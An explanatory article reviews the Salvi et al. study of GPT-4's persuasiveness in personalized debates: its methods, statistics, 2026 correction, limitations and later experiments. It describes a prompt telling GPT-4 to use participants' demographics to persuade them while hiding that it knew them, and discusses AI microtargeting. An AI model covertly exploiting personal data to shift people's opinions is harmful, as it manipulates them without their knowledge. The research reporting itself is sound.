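# The Salvi et al. study of GPT-4's persuasiveness in personalized online debates

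## How the debates were run and opinion change was measured

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West tested whether an AI system can change people's minds in a live debate, and whether a little personal information helps it do so. Most of the team worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. They had 900 people in the United States debate political and social questions in writing, either with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. In half of the debates, one side could see six basic facts about the other. The main finding was that GPT-4, when it had those facts, moved participants towards its side more than human opponents without them did.

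Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) released the first results in March 2024 in a preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which covered 820 participants, with 40 debates still to be held. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, reported the complete study of 900 participants. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without.

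Most earlier experiments on AI persuasion had people read something. For example, in the three experiments reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues asked 4,829 Americans how much they supported a policy, showed them a single message, and asked again. The experiments took place at the end of 2022. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, raised support by roughly 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Two of the experiments also tested messages by ordinary people, which did about as well. But readers in such a study can't raise objections and get replies. Salvi and his co-authors wanted to study back-and-forth debate, partly because companies build chatbots for conversation. They also wanted people and an LLM to do the same task so that they could compare the two directly.

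They also wanted to test microtargeting, which means tailoring a persuasive message to an individual or a small group. The practice became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on the 2016 Trump campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) says the firm inferred people's personality traits from their online behaviour and wrote messages to match. Profiling each target and writing for them by hand is expensive, but an LLM could make the writing nearly free. Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same argument, which some political scientists doubt, and early tests with LLMs had conflicting results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailored messages from GPT-4 did no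 better than its untargeted ones.

The personalization in the debate experiment was based on a person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, which was crude compared with Cambridge Analytica's ambitions. West, quoted in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, called this a "scant amount of information" compared with what a model might extract from someone's social media.

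### A debate from start to finish

Participants used a website the researchers had built on Empirica, a platform for live experiments with several people at once. They started with a short survey, which collected the six facts. Every five minutes, the site randomly assigned each person who had finished the survey to a condition and matched them with an opponent. It also randomly chose a topic for each pair and who would argue for the proposition (PRO) and who against it (CON).

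The next stage lasted one minute. Participants saw the proposition, for example "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and rated their agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They also rated how much they had thought about the question before. They did not yet know which side they would argue, so they could not have adjusted their agreement rating to match it.

The two sides then debated in a simplified version of the format used in academic debating competitions. Each side had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut the opponent's opening, and three to write a conclusion that could answer the rebuttal or restate their case. Every participant therefore wrote an argument for their assigned side before reading their opponent's.

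After the debate, participants filled in an exit survey. They rated their agreement with the proposition again, on the same scale, and said whether they thought their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers told them the answer only after that. The instructions had told participants to be as persuasive as possible and not to treat the session as a game of detecting the AI. The median participant took 16 minutes to complete the whole session.

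Assigning sides at random helped match people quickly and keep the comparison between conditions fair. It also meant that some people argued, under a time limit, for positions they did not hold.

### The conditions and the count of participants

The team varied three factors in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The opponent was a human or GPT-4, the opponent either saw the participant's survey answers or didn't, and the topic came from a low, medium or high cluster of opinion strength. The team ran 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations.

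The study had four conditions, not counting differences in topic. In the Human–Human condition, the baseline for the main results, two participants debated without any personal information about each other. In the Human–AI condition, a participant debated GPT-4, which had no personal information about them. In the Human–AI (personalized) condition, GPT-4 was given the participant's survey answers and told to use them. In the Human–Human (personalized) condition, two participants debated and one of them could see the other's answers.

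| Condition | Debates | Participants | Analysed data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Human | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human–AI | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Human–Human (personalized) | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Human–AI (personalized) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The 600 debates involved 900 people because some were between two participants and others were between one participant and GPT-4. The analysis uses 750 data points. In an ordinary Human–Human debate, both people's changes of opinion count, because neither opponent had personal information about the other. In the personalized human condition, only the debater who did not receive the opponent's profile counts. That person's change of opinion measures the persuasiveness of an informed human, which can be compared with that of an informed GPT-4.

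The preprint reports 80 fewer participants because the team had finished only 110 of the 150 debates in the personalized human condition at that stage, and each of those debates involved two people.

### Choosing the topics

The researchers began with 60 candidate propositions from sources such as ProCon.org and lists of practice topics for school debaters. They wanted propositions that anyone could understand and argue either way without looking things up, so they immediately excluded one about keeping the filibuster in the US Senate as too technical.

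In November 2023, the researchers paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 60 candidate propositions. The workers scored each one from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how debatable it seemed. The researchers included a decoy about whether people should work twenty months per year, and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed to disagree. They then removed the 10 propositions on which raters leaned most heavily to one side, and then the 20 that raters found least debatable.

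The researchers sorted the remaining 30 topics by strength, the average distance of the raters' agreement scores from the neutral point of 3. A rater who answers 1 or 5 therefore contributes 2. The ten lowest-scoring topics formed the low cluster, which includes keeping the penny in circulation. The medium cluster includes using animals for scientific research, and the high cluster includes considering race in college admissions.

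Some of the placements are odd, with abortion and the death penalty classed as low-strength topics and school uniforms and the value of arts education as high-strength ones. The low and medium clusters also nearly touch, since the last topic in one and the first in the other both score 1.0 in the team's published ratings. The raters were a different group from the debaters, and Salvi and colleagues noted in the preprint that the clusters correlate very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt before their debates. "High-strength" is therefore best read as a label for ten topics, and only loosely as a sign that the people debating them had firm views.

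### GPT-4's instructions

The researchers used the gpt-4-0613 version of GPT-4 and gave it written instructions, or a prompt, at each stage. The preprint includes all the prompts. In the first, they told GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate, gave it the topic and its side, and requested an opening argument of one or two sentences. They also told it to avoid flourishes such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not to address the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The rebuttal prompt included the participant's opening, and the conclusion prompt included the participant's rebuttal. Each prompt had the same length limit.

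In the personalized condition, the opening prompt had an extra passage listing the participant's six survey answers, with the word "important!" beside political orientation. It instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to find arguments more likely to convince this opponent, but not to mention any of the characteristics or reveal that it knew them. This passage was the only personalization on the AI side. The researchers did not train the model for the task, and the prompt contains no advice on which arguments suit which kind of person.

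### Participants and preregistration

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to be at least 18 and, because so many of the topics concern American politics, located in the United States. Each could debate only once and received a flat payment of about US$3.15. The sample was split almost evenly between men and women and was fairly young, with 34.1% between 25 and 34 and only 4.8% aged 65 or older.

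The researchers banned AI tools, because a participant secretly using ChatGPT would have spoiled the comparison, and they read every debate. They excluded 20 debates for signs of LLM use or plagiarism, such as implausibly fast typing, and 13 more for empty, incomplete or nonsensical answers. They recruited new participants to replace those in the excluded debates, none of which are among the 900.

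The team preregistered the study on 18 December 2023 by filing a dated public plan of the design and analysis. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the flattering one. The plan described nine conditions in a 3 × 3 design, crossing the three topic clusters with Human–Human, Human–AI and Human–AI (personalized) debates. The personalized human condition was optional, to be run on some of the topics if resources allowed. The team ended up running it on all 30 topics at full size and redescribed the design as 2 × 2 × 3. Salvi and colleagues disclose the change and give the originally planned analysis in their supplementary material. The change seems fairly benign, since it added a comparison and kept the planned ones.

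### Turning answers into a measure of persuasion

The researchers recoded every answer into an aligned agreement score, on which a higher number means closer to the opponent's side. If $A$ is the original answer, the aligned score is $6 - A$ for participants assigned PRO and $A$ for those assigned CON. The raw score can't show persuasion by itself, because a move from 4 to 3 on school uniforms, for example, brings a participant closer to an opponent who argues against uniforms but further from one who argues for them.

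Take a participant assigned PRO on school uniforms who answers 4 before the debate and 3 after it. The recoding turns 4 into 2 and leaves 3 as 3. On the aligned scale this person has gone from 2 to 3, one point toward the opponent. Had the same person been assigned CON, the scores would have stayed at 4 and 3, and the result would be one point away from the opponent. (The journal article as first printed had the wrong superscripts in this passage, so that it compared the post-debate score with itself. The 2026 correction repairs that too.)

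The recoding assumes that agreeing with a proposition is the same as disagreeing equally strongly with its opposite, which seems reasonable for questions like these. Because sides were assigned at random, some participants agreed with their opponent from the start. Someone who strongly opposes uniforms but has to argue for them begins at 5 on the aligned scale and cannot move any closer to their opponent's position.

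### Odds, intervals and significance

The five answers are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on the odds of finishing above a given point on the aligned scale, rather than on average scores. Their model also accounted for each participant's starting score.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In an invented example, 25 of 100 participants in one condition finish above 3, so the odds are 25 to 75, or one third. In another condition 40 of 100 do, so the odds are 40 to 60, or two thirds. Dividing two thirds by one third gives an odds ratio of 2, written as +100% in the article's notation. Likewise, "+81.2%" means an odds ratio of 1.812. The odds doubled in the example while the share of people rose from 25% to 40%, so a percentage change in odds is not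 a percentage of people persuaded. The model estimates one odds ratio for each condition and applies it at every cut-off, from finishing above 1 to finishing above 4.

A different sample of 900 people would have produced somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed the range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. In the article's figures, 0% means no difference between two conditions, so an interval that includes both negative and positive values leaves open which condition was more persuasive.

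The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions did not really differ. Salvi and his co-authors call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, the usual threshold. A higher P value does not show that the two conditions are equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The team did not calculate beforehand how many participants they would need to detect a difference of a given size, and justified their sample size by its similarity to those of earlier studies.

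One condition can differ significantly from the baseline while a second does not, even when the difference between the two conditions is not significant. Determining whether personalized GPT-4 is more persuasive than plain GPT-4 therefore requires comparing their results directly, rather than comparing each with human debaters.

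## What the randomized comparisons show

Personalized GPT-4 was the only opponent that differed significantly from the Human–Human baseline. Participants who faced it had 81.2% higher odds of finishing above any given point on the aligned scale. GPT-4 without personal data did somewhat better than the baseline, and humans with personal data somewhat worse, but chance could easily account for both differences.

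### The regression model

These estimates come from a partial proportional odds model, a type of regression for answers that fall in a fixed order. It uses the ranking of the five answers without assuming equal steps between them. The model assumes that each person's underlying opinion lies on a continuous scale, and that each answer covers a range of that scale whose width is unknown.

In simplified notation, the formula that Salvi and colleagues give in the preprint is

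$$\ln \frac{P(Y > a)}{P(Y \le a)} = \alpha_a + \gamma_a Y_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_X X$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y$ are the aligned scores before and after the debate and $a$ is a cut-off from 1 to 4. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of finishing above the cut-off, and $\alpha_a$ is a constant for each cut-off. $T$ stands for the participant's condition, and $X$ for any extra variables, of which the main analysis has none. A positive $\beta_T$ means higher odds of finishing closer to the opponent. Raising $e$ to the power of $\beta_T$ gives the odds ratio. The preprint's coefficient for personalized GPT-4 was 0.60, for example, and $e^{0.60}$ is about 1.82.

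The model is "partial" because only some of its effects are the same at every cut-off. $\beta_T$ has no subscript $a$, so each condition has a single odds ratio. The effect of the starting score, $\gamma_a$, can change from one cut-off to the next. The researchers used a Brant–Wald test to check whether constant effects fit the data. The test clearly rejected a constant effect for the starting scores and did not reject one for any of the conditions, although the result for informed humans was close to significance (P = 0.06).

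Two participants in the same debate read each other's arguments, so their answers may be related. The team also allowed for this, because treating the answers as unrelated could have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Each condition against the baseline

| Condition, compared with Human–Human | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–AI (personalized) | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
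| Human–AI | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human–Human (personalized) | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

The 40 debates that were missing from the preprint barely changed the picture. The earlier estimates were +81.7%, +21.3% and −17.4%.

In the journal article, Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal data as "on par with" human opponents, a stronger claim than the results justify. Its true effect could plausibly be a little below that of humans, or nearly as large as the estimate for personalized GPT-4. Seeing a profile might also have made human debaters considerably worse or moderately better. To show that two conditions are about equal, a study must be large enough that the whole confidence interval covers only differences everyone would agree are negligible. The intervals in this study are far too wide to show that.

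Random assignment can still leave one group with more Republicans than another, for example. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues therefore added all six survey answers to the model, and the coefficient for personalized GPT-4 changed little, from 0.60 to 0.57. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending up closer to their opponent's position (P = 0.02), whoever the opponent was. But this was the only significant result among 25 demographic coefficients, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one. The analysis did not estimate whether GPT-4 was more persuasive with some groups than with others.

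### What +81.2% and 64.4% mean

If 40% of baseline participants finish above some point on the scale, their odds of doing so are 40 to 60, or 0.667. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 1.208, which corresponds to a share of about 55%. With personalized GPT-4, about 15 more people in every hundred would therefore finish above that point. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to shares of 46% and 63%.

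Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a probability. They write that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, given that the two were not equally persuasive. This number is the odds ratio in another form:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

Suppose 54.7% of participants who debated personalized GPT-4 finished above the cut-off, compared with 40% of baseline participants with the same starting score. If we pair one participant from each group at random, only the GPT-4 participant finished above the cut-off in 0.547 × 0.6, or 32.8%, of pairs, and only the baseline participant did in 0.453 × 0.4, or 18.1%. In the remaining 49%, both did or neither did. Without those ties, the GPT-4 participant is ahead in 32.8 out of every 50.9 pairs, or 64.4%. A different baseline share would change the number of ties but not the 64.4%.

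The 64.4% figure compares pairs of people from separate debates, though some press coverage treated it as the share of debates won. Nobody judged a winner in the debates. Leaving out ties also makes the advantage look larger. If each tie in the example counted as half a win for each side, the figure would be 57%. The uncertainty in the odds ratio also applies to the 64.4%, giving an interval from about 56% to 72%.

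### Movement towards and away from the opponent

An odds ratio gives little sense of how far people moved. For a rough estimate, Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a linear regression, which they consider less suitable for this kind of data. Participants who debated personalized GPT-4 shifted an average of 0.36 points further towards their opponent on the five-point scale than those in the baseline group (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60), equivalent to about one in three participants moving one extra point.

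Much of this gap comes from people in the baseline moving away from their opponents' positions. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that Human–Human participants ended an average of 0.22 points further from their opponent than they began, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 ended 0.14 points closer. The baseline's movement away makes up about three fifths of the 0.36-point difference. Participants who debated GPT-4 without personal data, or humans who had such data, also moved away from their opponents on average.

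The movement towards personalized GPT-4 is small enough that it could be chance. The preprint gives a standard deviation of 1.18 for those 150 participants. A rough calculation from that figure, not reported in the preprint, gives a standard error of about 0.10 and a P value of roughly 0.15 for the hypothesis that their average movement was zero. By the same method, the baseline's movement away is clearly distinguishable from zero. There is therefore good evidence that personalized GPT-4 did better than uninformed humans, but weak evidence that it moved people towards its side in absolute terms.

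The researchers call the movement away from the opponent a backfire reaction. Participants moved towards the side they had been assigned, which was often not their own, so the term does not mean that they became surer of what they already believed. Salvi and his co-authors suspect that people partly persuaded themselves, since everyone wrote an opening argument before reading the opponent's. This included the people who debated GPT-4, so self-persuasion alone does not explain why the conditions differed. It would mean, however, that personalized GPT-4 had to counter a drift towards the participant's assigned side, and that the absolute changes might be quite different among people who had not first argued the opposite case.

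### The September 2026 correction

The 81.2% figure comes from a comparison in which both the kind of opponent and the opponent's access to personal data differ. Only the direct comparison between the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of the data.

Both the preprint and the article as first published gave a P value of 0.04 for this comparison. The researchers concluded that GPT-4-based microtargeting "strongly outperforms" both GPT-4 without personal data and microtargeting by humans. In the correction, Salvi and colleagues attribute the P value to a calculation error. When they re-ran the analysis with the correct reference category (the condition with which the others are compared), P was 0.0678. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data than without, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

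The 48.7% estimate follows from figures already in the article. Dividing the odds ratio for personalized GPT-4 (1.812) by the one for plain GPT-4 (1.219) gives about 1.49. Changing the reference category affects which differences the model displays, but not its fit. The correction therefore left the estimated advantage unchanged and changed only its certainty.

Salvi et al. withdrew the claim that personalized GPT-4 outperforms plain GPT-4. In the corrected article, they acknowledge that this comparison cannot conclusively show that personalization adds a benefit. They also advise caution about attributing the whole advantage to personal data, since GPT-4's general persuasiveness may be responsible. They kept the main result against the human baseline, which the error did not affect, and still call the effect "particularly remarkable". They also kept the claim that GPT-4 used personal information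 more effectively than humans did.

The correction seems to have missed a sentence in the Discussion. There, Salvi and colleagues ask why debates with personalized GPT-4 were "significantly more effective" than those with plain GPT-4, a finding they have since withdrawn. The correction lists no change to that sentence.

Salvi et al. attribute the lack of significance to limited statistical power, meaning that the study had too few participants to detect the difference reliably. This is plausible, since each of the two GPT-4 conditions had only 150 people. But a small sample is a reason to remain unsure whether personalization had an effect, rather than to conclude that it did or didn't. If personal data made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, rather than the 4% first reported. Neither figure justifies the original article's confident wording.

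The estimates can also be used to roughly divide the headline effect, because 1.219 × 1.487 is about 1.81. On the model's logarithmic scale, GPT-4's advantage without data accounts for about a third of the total, and adding data accounts for the other two thirds. Neither part is statistically significant by itself. GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than humans without it, but the experiment doesn't reliably show how much each part contributed.

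### Whether GPT-4 used personal data better than humans did

GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than humans with the same data. Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.812 by the humans' 0.843 gives 2.15, and a conservative calculation from the published intervals gives a P value below 0.01. However, a stronger debater could have this advantage without making better use of the data. The claim that Salvi et al. kept is about how much each debater gained from having the data.

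For GPT-4, adding the data multiplied the odds by 1.487. For humans, it multiplied them by 0.843, which is a loss. The ratio of these two gains is about 1.76, and the retained claim requires it to be above 1. Salvi and colleagues report no test of this ratio in the article's main text or the correction, but the published intervals are enough for an approximate one. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*, a paper on statistical methods, contains the usual formula, which divides the logarithm of the ratio by the combined standard error:

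$$z = \frac{\ln(1.487 / 0.843)}{\sqrt{0.217^2 + 0.193^2}} \approx 1.95$$

The numbers under the square root are the standard errors implied by the two intervals. A $z$ of 1.95 corresponds to a P value of about 0.05, and the interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.0 to 3.1. This approximation is not the researchers' own result. It treats the two gains as independent, which is nearly right because they come from different participants, but it is too crude to show whether the P value is above or below 0.05. A proper test would use the debate data, which the team has made public.

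GPT-4 may well have used the personal data better than human debaters did, but the evidence is borderline. Part of the gap comes from humans doing worse when they had a profile, a drop that could easily have been due to chance.

### Results by topic

Salvi and colleagues also ran separate regressions for the low-, medium- and high-strength topic clusters. Personalized GPT-4 had a significant advantage over the baseline in the low and medium clusters. In the high cluster the estimate was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). The other two conditions did not differ significantly from the baseline in any cluster.

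GPT-4 may keep its advantage when opinions are strong. The estimate for the high cluster, +64.2%, is large, and the overall figure of +81.2% falls well within its interval. The estimate is less precise than the overall one because the cluster contains only a third of the debates.

Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug. The drug reduces the risk of death by 27% among older patients and 29% among younger ones, yet only the first result is significant, because the trial has nearly twice as many older patients. A direct test of the difference between the age groups gives a P value of 0.89. *p value variability and subgroup testing* has a similar example, in which a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect is split into two equal halves. Even if the effect is identical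 in both halves, there is a 50% chance that it will be significant in only one of them.

The experiment grouped debate topics into three clusters by strength. Judging by the width of the confidence interval for high-strength topics, a cluster of that size had a little over a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of +81.2%. If GPT-4's advantage had been the same on every topic, the chance of significant results in all three clusters would have been less than one in ten. Showing that the effect was weaker on high-strength topics would require comparing the clusters directly, and the article's main text includes no such test.

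The result for the high cluster also depends on the analysis. In their preregistered 3 × 3 analysis, which leaves out the informed human debaters, Salvi and colleagues found a significant advantage for personalized GPT-4 in all three clusters. This is another reason not to read much into the P value of 0.14.

The clusters are a poor guide to how firmly the debaters held their views. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues found that a topic's cluster made almost no difference to whether participants changed their answer in either direction. Participants' starting positions mattered more. People who began at 2 or 4 had 73.3% higher odds of changing their answer than people who began at the neutral point, while those who began at 1 or 5 changed about as often as the neutral group. Changes were also less common on topics that the original raters felt they knew well.

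## What might explain the result, and the limits of the design

Random assignment lets the experiment show that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents changed opinions more than humans without such information did, but not why. Salvi and his co-authors looked for clues in what the debaters wrote and in participants' guesses about who their opponents were. They randomized neither, so this evidence is mostly correlational, and a feature associated with persuasion may not have caused it.

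### How GPT-4 and the humans wrote

The researchers combined everything each debater wrote and analysed it with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions, and scores how formal and analytical a text is. They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which uses the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. They found that GPT-4 wrote much more analytically than humans, and its texts were shorter and harder to read. Humans used words like "I" and "you" more often.

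The team also ran the opening arguments through a classifier trained to recognize social features of language. GPT-4 relied more on factual knowledge. Humans appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent, expressed more support and trust, and told more stories.

The prompt caused some of these differences by limiting the length of GPT-4's texts and discouraging it from addressing its opponent directly. Salvi and colleagues suggest that prompting GPT-4 to use less logic and express more support and trust might make it more persuasive.

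These measures describe how each group wrote but don't show which features changed anyone's mind. A dry, analytical style may have made GPT-4 more or less persuasive, or had no effect.

### Whether personal data changed the arguments

On all these measures, GPT-4's texts were very similar with and without personal data, and so were the humans' texts. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that personalization changed which issues GPT-4 raised, rather than how it wrote about them. In an invented example, GPT-4 might argue that school uniforms save families money when debating an unemployed participant, and that they improve discipline when debating an older one. The two arguments could have the same length, tone and reading level.

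This hypothesis is plausible, and the article's supplement includes debates in which GPT-4 seems to tailor its case well. But hand-picked examples can't show how often GPT-4 did this or whether it worked. The hypothesis also explains a difference between the two GPT-4 conditions, and the corrected study no longer establishes that difference.

The prompts in the preprint by Salvi and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. The instruction to persuade the opponent appeared only in the passage containing the participant's profile. Plain GPT-4 was told only to argue its side concisely, which made it the only kind of debater without persuasion as an explicit goal. Any real gap between the two GPT-4 conditions could therefore come partly from that instruction rather than from the profile data.

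### Who participants thought they were debating

In the exit survey, about three quarters of the participants who had debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. Those who had debated a human were right only 52.0% of the time (95% CI 47.3% to 56.7%), which is no better than guessing. The first figure overstates how well people could spot AI, because they also mistook nearly half of the human opponents for AI. Participants tended to think easy-to-read texts were written by humans.

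People who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who thought they had faced a human (95% CI +3.0% to +83.3%, P = 0.03). Salvi and colleagues offer two explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Believing that the opponent was an AI may have made it easier to concede, since there was no other person to lose to. Or participants who read unusually well-written arguments may have concluded that an AI wrote them, in which case the strength of the arguments would explain both the change of opinion and the guess.

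The first explanation could affect the main result, because participants were more likely to suspect they were debating an AI when they were. The researchers therefore controlled for whether participants believed their opponent was an AI. The estimated advantage of personalized GPT-4 over the human baseline fell from +81.2% to +70.2% (95% CI +17.8% to +146.0%) but was still significant.

A rough calculation also suggests that the beliefs had a small role. About 75% of people who debated GPT-4 thought they had faced an AI, compared with 48% of those who debated a human. Suppose the belief itself caused the whole 37.4% increase in odds. On the model's logarithmic scale, the 27-point gap in beliefs would then contribute

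$$0.27 \times \ln 1.374 \approx 0.09$$

while the total effect of personalized GPT-4 is $\ln 1.812 \approx 0.59$. The belief would explain about a seventh of it.

Neither calculation is conclusive. Participants reported their beliefs after the debate, so the debate may have influenced those beliefs, and controlling for something the treatment affects can bias the result. Salvi and his co-authors infer that the effect seems to come from AI's ability to generate better arguments. That may be right, but the analysis of beliefs includes no measure of how good the arguments were.

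### Experiments that randomized the label

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly telling people that they are talking to a human or an AI, while an LLM writes the replies in both cases. Three teams have done so, with conflicting results.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments that Tomaino published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an LLM that argued against their initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued back less. They disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

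Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI's opinions are fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing leads people to think of more reasons for what they already believe, so those who argue less stay more open to the other side.

Tomaino reports that the AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or when they gave participants an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message that they couldn't answer. Salvi's participants had the goal of persuading their opponent, and everyone had a rebuttal stage. If Tomaino's explanation is right, it probably accounts for little of GPT-4's advantage in those debates.

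Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that telling people they were talking to an AI rather than an "expert" made no significant difference to how much the AI persuaded them. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim that they believed, and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argue against it. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 21% suspected an AI, but the difference was still not significant when the researchers excluded them.

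Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that labeling a chatbot as an AI made it less persuasive about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the opposite of what they had expected. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly 6 points more among those who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the groups less comparable, though the excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief.

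The effect of the label may depend on the subject and on people's goals in the conversation. None of these experiments used formal debates with assigned sides, so they can't show which explanation of the 37.4% association is correct. They do show that believing an opponent is an AI doesn't reliably make people easier to persuade. Salvi and colleagues suggest repeating their own experiment with participants who know from the start whether their opponent is a human or an AI.

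### Arguing for an assigned side

If people argue less convincingly for views they don't share, assigning sides at random could have exaggerated GPT-4's advantage over human opponents.

Salvi and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They added opponents' pre-debate views to the statistical model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main analysis using only human opponents who already agreed with the side they were defending. Personalized GPT-4 still did better, with an estimated advantage of +122.8% (95% CI +6.2% to +367.3%, P = 0.03).

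The second check is more informative. GPT-4's estimated advantage grew when its human rivals were sincere, whereas it should have shrunk if GPT-4 had won only because they were insincere. This makes it less likely that insincerity explains the whole result. However, the sample was small and the interval runs from almost no advantage to odds more than four times as high, so the true advantage over sincere rivals could still be much smaller than 81.2%.

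Both checks deal with the opponent's sincerity, but some of the participants whose opinions the study measured were also arguing against their own views. When they moved towards the opponent, they became surer of an opinion they already held rather than giving one up. The main estimate combines both kinds of change, although people usually defend what they think when others try to persuade them outside the experiment. Salvi and colleagues recommend that future studies match people who really disagree.

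### The format, the time limits and the people

The debates followed a fixed sequence, and both sides were anonymous. In ordinary online arguments, people can ignore a point, change the subject or leave, and they often know something about the person they are talking to. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their work as a proof of concept rather than a realistic test of how persuasive LLMs are on social media.

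The time limits may have hurt the human debaters, especially those who had a profile of their opponent. These debaters had to read the profile, work out what it implied and write an opening argument in the same four minutes as everyone else. This makes it harder to interpret the claim that GPT-4 used personal data better than humans did, because the informed humans may have lacked time rather than skill. The study had no condition in which they could prepare.

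The human debaters were also ordinary Prolific workers, who differ from the US population and from social media users. Salvi and colleagues suggest testing competitive debaters and political campaigners as well, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since done so with other AI systems in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). The GPT-4 experiment compares the model only with these participants under these rules.

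The human debaters also had little reason to try hard, since their flat payment did not depend on changing the opponent's mind. An adequate but half-hearted argument would have passed the researchers' quality checks. A bonus for persuading the opponent might have made the human baseline harder to beat.

Some participants may have used AI without being caught. This would probably have made GPT-4's advantage look smaller, because some of the "human" arguments would have come from an LLM. The researchers also did not collect or analyse the data blind, so they could have known a debate's condition when deciding whether to exclude it. However, they excluded few debates and had committed in advance to screening for AI use.

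### What the experiment did not test

Participants gave their final opinion once, soon after the debate. The experiment can't show whether any change in opinion lasted a week, or whether participants would have acted on it. Some may also have changed their rating because they felt they had lost the argument, without changing their minds.

There was also no group that answered the same question twice without debating. The comparison between GPT-4 and human opponents doesn't need one, because both groups debated and answered twice. But without it, the study can't show how much any debate changed opinions in absolute terms. Ballot and colleagues had a control group whose confidence in conspiracy theories rose by only 0.8 points, so they could attribute nearly all of the 7-point fall in the AI-label group to the conversation. In the GPT-4 study, participants' average movement away from their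 human opponents' positions could come from the opponents' arguments, the participants' own writing or simply answering the question a second time.

Salvi and colleagues tested only one model, with one set of instructions for each condition. A different prompt might have changed GPT-4's advantage over humans, the effect of the personal data, or both. They expect that better prompts, further training or information about personality and moral values would make an LLM more persuasive, but they did not test any of these.

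## How the study was received and what later experiments found

Before the 2024 US election, West told EPFL that the preprint's result was "Cambridge Analytica on steroids". He was sure people would use LLMs to try to swing the vote. The journal article drew more coverage in May 2025, and some of it got the numbers wrong.

Springer Nature, which publishes the journal, wrote in its press release that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents" (reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*). The 64.4% is the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive, so two equally good debaters would each score 50%. Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’: AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, mistook it for a win rate. The headline of PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*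 claimed even more, although the human opponents were ordinary Prolific workers.

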